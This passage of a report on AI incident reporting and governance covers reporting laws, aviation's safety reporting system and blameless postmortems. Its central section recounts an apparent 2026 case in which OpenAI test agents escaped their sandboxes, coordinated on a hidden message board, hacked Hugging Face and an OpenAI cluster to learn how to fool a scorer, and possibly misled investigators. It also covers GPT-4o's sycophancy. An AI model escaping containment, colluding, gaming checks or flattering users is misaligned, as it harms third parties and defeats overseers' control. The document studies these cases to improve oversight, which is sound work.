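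It isn't clear what counts as one incident. The open questions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* include whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people, that could reasonably count as one incident or 10,000.

### Why companies hold back

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor writes that companies and governments have not collected and shared incidents alongside his database as he had hoped, and he gives liability as the main reason companies do not share. A person who sues for damages generally has to show harm, and an incident report is a written record of harm. The other side in a lawsuit can demand internal documents through a process called discovery, so an honest account of what failed, and of what engineers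 knew at the time, could be used against the company.

McGregor's main example is a March 2026 trial about social media addiction, in which a jury found Meta and Google liable and ordered them to pay damages. The parties to roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems too as products that can be defective, though this case was not about AI incidents. He also cites the chatbot company Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and the growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI.

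His argument is convincing about incentives, but he does not name a company whose lawyers stopped it from sharing incidents. Companies have other reasons to stay silent, such as embarrassment, rivalry and the worry that publishing a weakness will help attackers. Liability did not stop Anthropic from disclosing the false tip and the visa applications, though in both cases an outside body had received something from the model and might have traced it back.

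He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements. This would protect the company, but its engineers would receive rules without the stories behind them. An engineer might be told that no agent may hold a password for live data, but not what incident led to the rule. She could follow it, but she would find it harder to recognise a similar danger that it did not mention. Developers at other companies would not receive the story or the rule.

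### Can sharing reduce legal risk?

Records of failures can also help a company in court. McGregor tells legal staff that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the most effective way to measure and support that claim. Suppose a customer sues after an agent deletes her data. If the company logged 40 earlier deletions, restricted the agent's access and then logged only two in the following year, the records support its claim that it took reasonable care. The same records would be very damaging evidence if the company had changed nothing after the 40 deletions.

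Keeping no records isn't safe either, because engineers discuss failures in emails and chat messages, which a court can also order a company to hand over. A company that joins a sharing scheme can learn of a failure elsewhere and prevent the harm that would have led to a lawsuit. But once warned, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Sharing is therefore likely to reduce legal risk mainly for companies that act on what they learn. No study appears to have tested whether AI companies that share incidents get sued less.

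Governments can also make reporting less risky for companies. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force moved towards this. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that it encouraged regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, reports that the task force advised limiting regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report.

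That advice concerns regulators, so it would not stop a private person from suing, which is the risk McGregor describes. The federal law behind sharing information on cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

### Who has to report, and who reads the reports

Reporting systems usually aim either to help people learn or to hold someone accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. They suggest building separate systems for the two purposes. AI laws so far lean towards accountability.

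California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a company loses control of a model or someone tampers with or steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed.

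From 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information, so California will publish figures rather than accounts of individual incidents. There may be few incidents to count. Fischer and Presta judge that no case so far of an agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the law's definition. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 and allow only 72 hours to report an incident, but they use essentially the same definition.

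The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A hack that causes none of these may not qualify, although the European Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

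Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. Under the Commission's draft form, they can make this report before their investigation ends, because it only has to cover what went wrong and the probable cause. They give the definitive cause in a final report. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry, so the AI Office could learn a great deal that other developers do not.

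No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out, but in October 2026 the White House task force told AI companies that they were obliged to disclose incidents. Its statement named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, but no finished version appears to be public.

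The most detailed federal document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It excludes attacks in which a person tricks the model. The 20 visa applications seem to fit the definition, although they did no damage. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that made a control incident foreseeable or imminent.

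According to Hoefer, the guidance also creates channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies, and recommends sharing information publicly. Its definitions are the broadest of the schemes so far, but companies may ignore them. Intelligence and security agencies would also be among the readers, and a company may not want to admit incidents to them.

In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This can include weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. The members do not publish this information, so outsiders can't check how much they share or whether it includes embarrassing accounts of their own agents misbehaving. Smaller companies that are not members, such as Replit, would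 not receive the warnings.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who reads | Do near misses count? | Are lessons published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | State emergency office | Only when a model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | Combined information each year, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | No | No requirement |
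| US federal guidance | Organisations training or testing advanced agents, if they choose | Three federal agencies | Yes | Recommended |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Weaknesses and threats do | No |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | NASA analysts, then the public | Yes | Yes, as short accounts |

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves recording and reporting out of its long review to keep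 the scope manageable.

### How aviation turns reports into stories

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA pilots.

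The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who has nearly landed on the wrong runway can send NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it, sometimes phone the pilot for details, and remove anything that would identify the people or the airline. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it. Many accounts go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, prints short extracts in the reporters' own words, grouped around a theme such as fatigue or misheard instructions. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents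 or crimes.

The system deals with several of the filters at once. Pilots have a personal reason to report an event, and analysts publish extracts short enough to read in a few minutes. Most of the reports concern events in which nobody was hurt, so other crews can learn from a mistake before it kills anyone.

NASA warns users that the system's reports are voluntary and so cannot show how common a problem is. Its editors choose which accounts to print in the newsletter, and readers could come to fear the problems it covered most recently. Aviation gets its base rates from other systems, such as wildlife collision reports. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, according to Wei and Heim.

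It is also unclear how much safer the system has made flying. McGregor credits aviation's safety record to its habit of learning from every failure, but aircraft, radar and training improved over the same decades, and no randomized trial has measured the newsletter's effect.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would face two problems that aviation largely avoids. Pilots report partly to protect their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and the legal risk falls mostly on their employer, so individual immunity would motivate them less. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which company an account described.

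Both problems are smaller among the many companies that build products on those models. An account of a coding agent that deleted a customer's database could have come from any of thousands of firms. The reporting laws described above also largely don't cover these firms. Matias and Zhang point out that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that people can run publicly available models on their own machines. When one of these tools or models goes wrong, the company that built the model may have no way of knowing, so the person running it may be the only one who can report the incident.

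## What followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

OpenAI, whose agents carried out the break-in, paused part of its training and changed how it monitors its models. Other companies and governments responded mostly with letters, commitments and a lawsuit, some of which had earlier causes. It is hard to say how much the story itself influenced these responses, because almost everyone in the AI industry heard it within days, leaving no comparison group.

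### What happened

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, that had been left exposed online. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

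Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 21 July it said publicly that its models were responsible. According to Willison, who built a timeline from a talk by OpenAI, the company discovered this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

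### Five accounts of one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to two weaknesses in how the platform processed uploaded datasets. The company also drew a lesson for defenders from its use of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, to analyse the attack logs. Commercial AI models had refused the task because their safety filters could not tell a victim from an attacker. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that Hugging Face's business benefits when freely downloadable models look good. Its chief executive shared posts crediting GLM-5.2 with a heroic defence, but the model had only read the logs afterwards and had not identified the attacker.

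In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By this account, the models pursued a narrow goal too far, and a flaw in another company's software helped them break in. OpenAI did not mention in the statement that the agents had sent each other messages or that its staff had seen warning signs. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details.

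Journalists had to work from these early statements. Fatimah's (2026) article was titled *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the models broke in to steal the answers to their test. On the same day, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking.

Later evidence contradicted both claims. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack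 was outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

The agents already had a way to produce the answer to every task, which they had found within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they got each answer. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got their answers, so the effort gained them nothing. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrected the columnist's earlier reports that the agents had wanted the answer key.

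METR's account is the most detailed but is incomplete. OpenAI limited it to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. It also does not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the safeguards worked. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. They also admit they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

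The scope affects what people will remember. There are quotations, graphs and named agents for the attack on Hugging Face, but very little for the six days when agents were working their way into OpenAI's systems, which may have been the more serious part of the incident. Platformer cites the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who noted that public evidence does not rule out that agents left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had.

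OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, calls the incident a "warning shot" and puts more of the blame on the company. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

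It also admitted missing earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Agents later overloaded the software service. Security staff did not know the significance of what that team had seen. On 5 July, like the engineers at the space research centre, they fixed the fault without learning what it meant, and testing resumed.

| Account | What it makes the cause | What it leaves out |
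|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Weaknesses in how it processed datasets | Who attacked and why, which it did not know |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Models fixed on a narrow goal, and a flaw in outside software | The message board and the earlier warning signs |
| Early press reports | Models that "went rogue" to steal answers | That the agents could already produce the answers |
| METR, 26 August | Impossible tasks, and agents cooperating to fool the scorer | Training, safeguards, and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster |
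| OpenAI, 26 August | Training, impossible tasks, absent monitoring and missed signs | Most detail about the takeover of its cluster |

Each version suggests a different remedy, as the versions of Josie King's story did. The July press reports might have led a company to lock up its answer keys more carefully, but that would not have removed the motive METR found. METR's report would be more likely to lead a company to look for impossible tasks in its tests and give agents a way to stop.

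### Words, rules and changed practice

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By the end of August the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures.

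According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, policy leaders urged the Trump administration to investigate, writing, "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot." The Decoder reported that METR asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. In late August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on another letter, which urged AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training.

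On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is closer to a rule than a letter is, but its commitments are voluntary. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit could lead a court to impose requirements, but the state's claims are so far only allegations.

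The two companies involved made the clearest changes. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and set up faster alerts. OpenAI withdrew the main model from research use and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in such training or in testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

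OpenAI described these measures itself, and METR's agreement excluded any check of them. Reported use may not match real use, as with Ontario's surgical checklists, so outsiders would need to know how often OpenAI's staff actually stop a run.

Fewer changes are visible at other companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found its own models had escaped test environments too. Matias and Zhang noted similar cases at other firms. Looking for such cases is a change in behaviour, though the search may have happened only once. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

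| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face closes the weaknesses and speeds up alerts | Changed practice |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses some training | Changed practice |
| 28 July | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Words |
| 26 August | OpenAI describes its new monitoring requirements | Changed practice, by its own account |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary rules |
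| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | An attempt to enforce rules |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its training delay | Changed practice |

### Did the break-in cause these changes?

The break-in plainly caused some of what followed. California sued over the attack itself, and Hugging Face was repairing its own systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had led to the training pause. OpenAI gives two reasons for its stricter safeguards, the break-in and the capabilities of Astra, the model it was about to release, so it might have introduced some of them for Astra anyway.

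The staff letter is a more doubtful case, since it does not mention the break-in. The signatories wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the result. Anthropic had called on 4 June for a way to coordinate a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it cited its own research from June when it endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

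Among the signatories, one OpenAI employee wrote that "recent events" had shown the need for more work on alignment, while several others wrote only about competition and the speed of progress. Mowshowitz said the break-in had changed his view. He would previously have thought it premature to slow development, but now thought OpenAI might need to stop and fix its models.

As of 28 July, 3.3% of OpenAI's employees had signed, compared with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to figures reprinted by Mowshowitz. If the break-in had been most people's main reason for signing, OpenAI's staff might have signed at the highest rate, because it happened at their company. They may have felt less free to sign, but the pattern still suggests that people's existing views mattered a great deal. Anthropic, for example, may attract people who already worry about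 these risks.

The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, but the US government had been stepping in since the spring. In April, Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Nolan reports that by late July the administration had spent two months restricting new models. Officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two of them for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The break-in may have made companies more willing to sign, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

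Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, though he may have wanted mainly to reassure people that the company was not hiding an accident of its own. The break-in could still have influenced Anthropic's general outlook. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, had written after METR's report that the right response was to "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". He was stating an intention, which does not show that Anthropic would have trained the model sooner without the break-in.

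OpenAI's staff lived through the break-in, so the pause is weak evidence of how hearing about a failure affects people elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from May is a closer comparison. According to The Decoder, it documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across all the major companies, and no company appears to have paused training because of it. But the break-in also did more harm than an ordinary case of cheating on a test, so its severity may explain the stronger response better than the way people told the story.

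Company records could partly settle whether the story had an effect. If an uninvolved company had monitored 40% of its internal tests in April, 50% in May and 60% in June, reaching 80% in August would only continue the trend, just as England's infection rates were already falling when Matching Michigan began. A jump to 95% would be better evidence of an effect, especially if the comparison left out companies that were already monitoring everything.

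### Did attention move away from other risks?

No company appears to have published figures showing whether other safety work suffered. OpenAI said it moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say what they had worked on before. If they had been making models more capable, the move need not have taken anyone away from other safety work. If some had been working on how chatbots treat distressed users, the company may have reduced one risk and increased another.

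Platformer describes a study that provides a baseline for that second risk. The evaluation organisation Transluce tested chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. Earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% to 3% of cases, and their current models never did. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Platformer attributes the improvement partly to lawsuits. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before it disclosed the break-in, so that model's result can't show any loss of attention afterwards. If Transluce repeated the test on models developed after July 2026 and the rates had risen again, displaced effort would be one possible explanation.

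Staff time would be more direct evidence. A company could compare how much time its employees spent on each kind of risk in the first and second halves of 2026, and how long they took to fix reported problems of each kind. Counts of news stories would be easier to collect, but would measure only journalists' attention.

Reassigning staff to work on escaping agents would not necessarily be a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, so the company had probably been giving the problem too little attention. Whether it then gave it too much depends on what the reassigned staff would otherwise have prevented, and OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to find out.

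## How can an AI company tell incident stories well and test whether they work?

An AI company can take most of its method for telling incident stories from the postmortems that software companies write after outages, though there is little evidence that postmortems prevent later failures. Research on training suggests how to write better accounts, but only a trial would show whether the accounts change what engineers do, and many companies are too small to run one alone.

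### The blameless postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are any data loss, an outage above a set size, and a fault that the monitoring missed. Senior engineers review each draft, and the team then shares it as widely as possible.

The writers of a "blameless" incident report assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google takes this approach because staff who expect public shaming hide problems. A company that runs AI agents should probably treat an agent the same way, and ask why it could reach live data instead of why it lied.

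Google also teaches with old postmortems. A monthly newsletter features an interesting, well-written one, and reading clubs discuss others, some of them years old. In the Wheel of Misfortune exercise, new engineers re-enact a past outage, each playing a role, with the person who led the original response present. Choosing cases because they are interesting is a weakness, since they may not be the most harmful ones. An editor could instead group the year's incidents by type and choose stories from each type in proportion to the harm it caused.

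In a later chapter with the same title, Google describes one of its own outages. Staff were retiring a rack of servers when the automated process stopped partway, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to wipe was empty, and a bug made the software treat the empty list as meaning every machine. Within minutes it had wiped all the servers of that kind worldwide. Few users noticed, because Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere.

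The chapter compares a bad write-up of this outage with a good one. The bad one includes a complaint about "careless ignorance" and a proposal to make people less prone to error. The good one includes measurements, and every follow-up action has an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines goes offline. Google also warns against dramatic language, but a writer can still tell a story without it by describing what people did and in what order.

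### Evidence for postmortems

Three years after the wiped servers, Google had a similar incident, and it credits the earlier follow-up actions with greatly limiting the damage. Google also says its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures and no comparison with teams that work differently, and its tools presumably improved over the same years.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, offers better evidence because it publishes both its incident reports and the engineering work that follows. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) traced 477 incident reports written from 2015 to 2024. Engineers completed 72.6% of the tasks linked to these reports, compared with 61.6% of a random sample of other tasks. Most of that gap arose because the other tasks were more often duplicates or invalid.

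Follow-up was also slow. Engineers took a median of 68 days to close a task that came from an incident, compared with 29 days for other tasks. They gave incident tasks higher priority, but priority made little difference to the wait except in emergencies. 30% of the actions proposed in the reports had no link to a task or code change, so an outsider can't easily tell what became of them.

Postmortems at Wikimedia lead engineers to change their systems. More than half of the resulting code changes were to its server configuration files, often to improve monitoring and alerts. But Pope and Sillito did not examine whether outages became rarer, or whether people who only read a report worked differently afterwards. According to *Learning From Software Failures*, there is little research on how software teams apply such lessons, and the lessons' long-term effect remains uncertain.

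The evidence for discussing an event is stronger. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% over a control (d = .67). That effect is much larger than any difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics in the persuasion experiments. To count as a debrief, a session had to deal with a specific event, avoid punishment, draw on more than one source of information, and have participants work out lessons for themselves.

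Participants mostly reviewed something they had just done, and the definition excluded people who only received feedback. The result therefore supports the Wheel of Misfortune more than the newsletter. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of a later meta-analysis, reviews work better with an objective record such as a video. For an AI agent, that record could be its log. Most of the rigorous studies took place in training, so the effect at work is less certain.

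### Stories of error and stories of success

A safety team can tell staff how things went wrong or how somebody got it right. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, compared the two approaches with 59 experienced firefighters training to command at incidents. One group studied cases in which commanders made mistakes with severe consequences, while the other studied the same incidents handled without error. The researchers found "some support" for the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from their successes.

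In *Learning from others' failures* (2017), Bledow, Carette and colleagues later tested the idea on 50 students, who heard five recorded stories told by fictional managers. One story had two versions with the same lesson. In the first, an entrepreneur skips the market research, opens an expensive coffee shop beside a university and goes out of business. In the second, she does the research, opens in the city centre and succeeds.

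The students then worked on a written case about an advertising agency. Those who had heard stories of failure applied 9.35 of the lessons on average, against 7.47 for those who had heard stories of success (d = 0.67). They had also written down more lessons after each story, which seems to explain the gap. Students who regarded mistakes as a chance to learn benefited most. A company that punishes mistakes might learn less from such stories, but an experiment that tested 50 students within the hour can't establish that.

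Bledow and colleagues also describe a study of 71 heart surgeons over ten years and more than 6,500 operations. It found that surgeons learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes, as measured by deaths among their own patients. This evidence is from the top rung of the ladder, but the surgeons were not randomly assigned to colleagues, and they may have learned by watching and talking rather than from written stories.

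Incident reports may teach more if they also include what went right, such as an engineer noticing a destructive command and stopping it. In *After-event reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) studied soldiers on successive navigation exercises. Soldiers who reviewed both their failures and their successes after each day improved more than soldiers who reviewed only their failures. The soldiers were reviewing their own performance, so the finding may not carry over to reading about other people.

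### Pictures of the figures

A story of failure can lead readers to neglect the figures. In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) tested a remedy on prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at a Detroit airport. Participants imagined having angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart) and chose between bypass surgery and a less invasive procedure. They read the cure rate of each, then anecdotes from patients.

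When the cure rates were in prose, 41% of people chose bypass if the mix of good and bad anecdotes matched the rates, but only 20% did if it didn't. With a quiz and a pictograph, which shows a rate as marked figures out of a group, the shares were 38% and 44%, and chance could explain the difference between them. In a second study that tested the two aids separately, the quiz had no effect, but the pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%.

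A later, larger experiment was less encouraging. In *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater (2019) told people that a vitamin injection had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 headache patients in a trial. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whom the injection had not helped. Her case was already included in the 87.3%, so it added no information, but reading about it made people think much less of the treatment.

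In the last of their experiments, with 1,539 people, half saw a picture of 100 patients with the successes and failures in different colours. The picture raised belief in the treatment by about two thirds as much as the anecdote lowered it, but the anecdote lowered belief by the same amount with or without the picture. In Fagerlin and colleagues' second result, too, the picture may have made good odds look better without weakening the effect of the anecdotes.

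People's existing preferences can also distort how they read an icon array. *Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays* (2026) reports that participants skewed the risks in favour of the treatment they already preferred. An engineer who has decided that her agent is safe may do the same. An icon array of the company's own figures is easy to make and probably worth printing beside the story, but it will correct only part of the story's influence on readers.

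### OpenAI's flattery update on one page

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. On 2 May OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described in detail how the company trains and checks its models. Willison (2025), who had found the first explanation thin, compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

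The second account is long, and staff elsewhere are unlikely to read it all. A one-page version might look like this.

| Part of the page | Text |
|---|---|
| What happened | On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. |
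| How many people it affected | Unknown. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which sets a rough ceiling. Nobody has published a count of harmful answers. |
| Causes in the system | Training began to reward answers that users rated with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable ones. Combined with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. No test required for launch measured flattery. Trial users liked the model, and OpenAI gave that more weight than expert testers' sense that something was off. |
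| What to do | When an experienced tester reports a doubt that no test covers, then the person in charge of the launch holds it until somebody has checked that doubt. |
| A larger risk to keep working on | People relying on answers that are plausible but wrong. This happens in ordinary use and rarely makes the news. |

OpenAI had committed to blocking launches based on human judgement even when the measurements look good. The action turns that promise into the kind of plan that strengthened the letters to clinicians in Los Angeles, by adding who acts and when. A company could also show the page when somebody opens the launch checklist, much as Farsight put incident news beside the prompt.

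OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, but it does not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out fine. Without that base rate, readers can't tell how useful the testers' unease was as a warning. If testers always feel uneasy, holding every launch would cause long delays and catch few problems. A company that logged each doubt and its outcome would soon have a rate to include in its incident stories.

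The page also leaves out the most gripping material. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, quotes a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Opening with one of their stories would attract more readers. But the commentary points out that such cases began before the update and that nobody knows how common they are, so readers could easily blame the update for harm that has other causes and would continue after OpenAI withdrew it.

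The choice of risk in the last line of the table is a judgement. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that AI safety work focuses too much on obvious failures and too little on quiet ones such as overreliance, but it doesn't estimate how common the quiet ones are. A company with figures on its own products should use them to choose the risk, and change the line when the figures change.

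### A trial of the story, the figures and the rule

OpenAI's case would be hard to test because a company launches a major update only a few times a year. A trial needs a decision that many engineers make often, such as what to let an AI agent do to live data. The Replit deletion involves that kind of decision, so a company could use it in a trial and randomly assign its teams to one of four groups.

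| Group | What its teams receive |
|---|---|
| Story | An account of how the agent came to delete Lemkin's live database |
| Figures | A picture of how many in every 100 of the company's own agents can delete live data, with last year's number of deletions |
| Rule | "Give no agent permission to delete live data unless a colleague approves it" |
| All three | One page with the story, the picture and the rule |

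The company would check its access records 60 days later to find the share of engineers who have no agent with unapproved permission to delete live data. The analysis should include everyone the company sent a message to, even those who never opened it, because a story's main advantage may be that more people read it.

Everyone on a team should receive the same message because colleagues talk and forward emails. The organisers should also write up several incidents in each form, to avoid the single-message design that O'Keefe and Hoeken criticise.

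In the closest earlier study, *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems*, students made similar design decisions whatever they had read, but those given failure stories mistook noncritical parts for critical ones more often than those given only guidelines. The trial should therefore also count permissions that engineers removed and soon had to restore. It should also track how quickly the same teams fix other kinds of safety problems, in case the story has drawn their attention away.

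A fifth group that receives nothing would show whether any message works at all, since engineers may be tightening access anyway. If the company's software can block such permissions, the company should block them for everyone and save the trial for decisions that need judgement.

### How many people the trial needs

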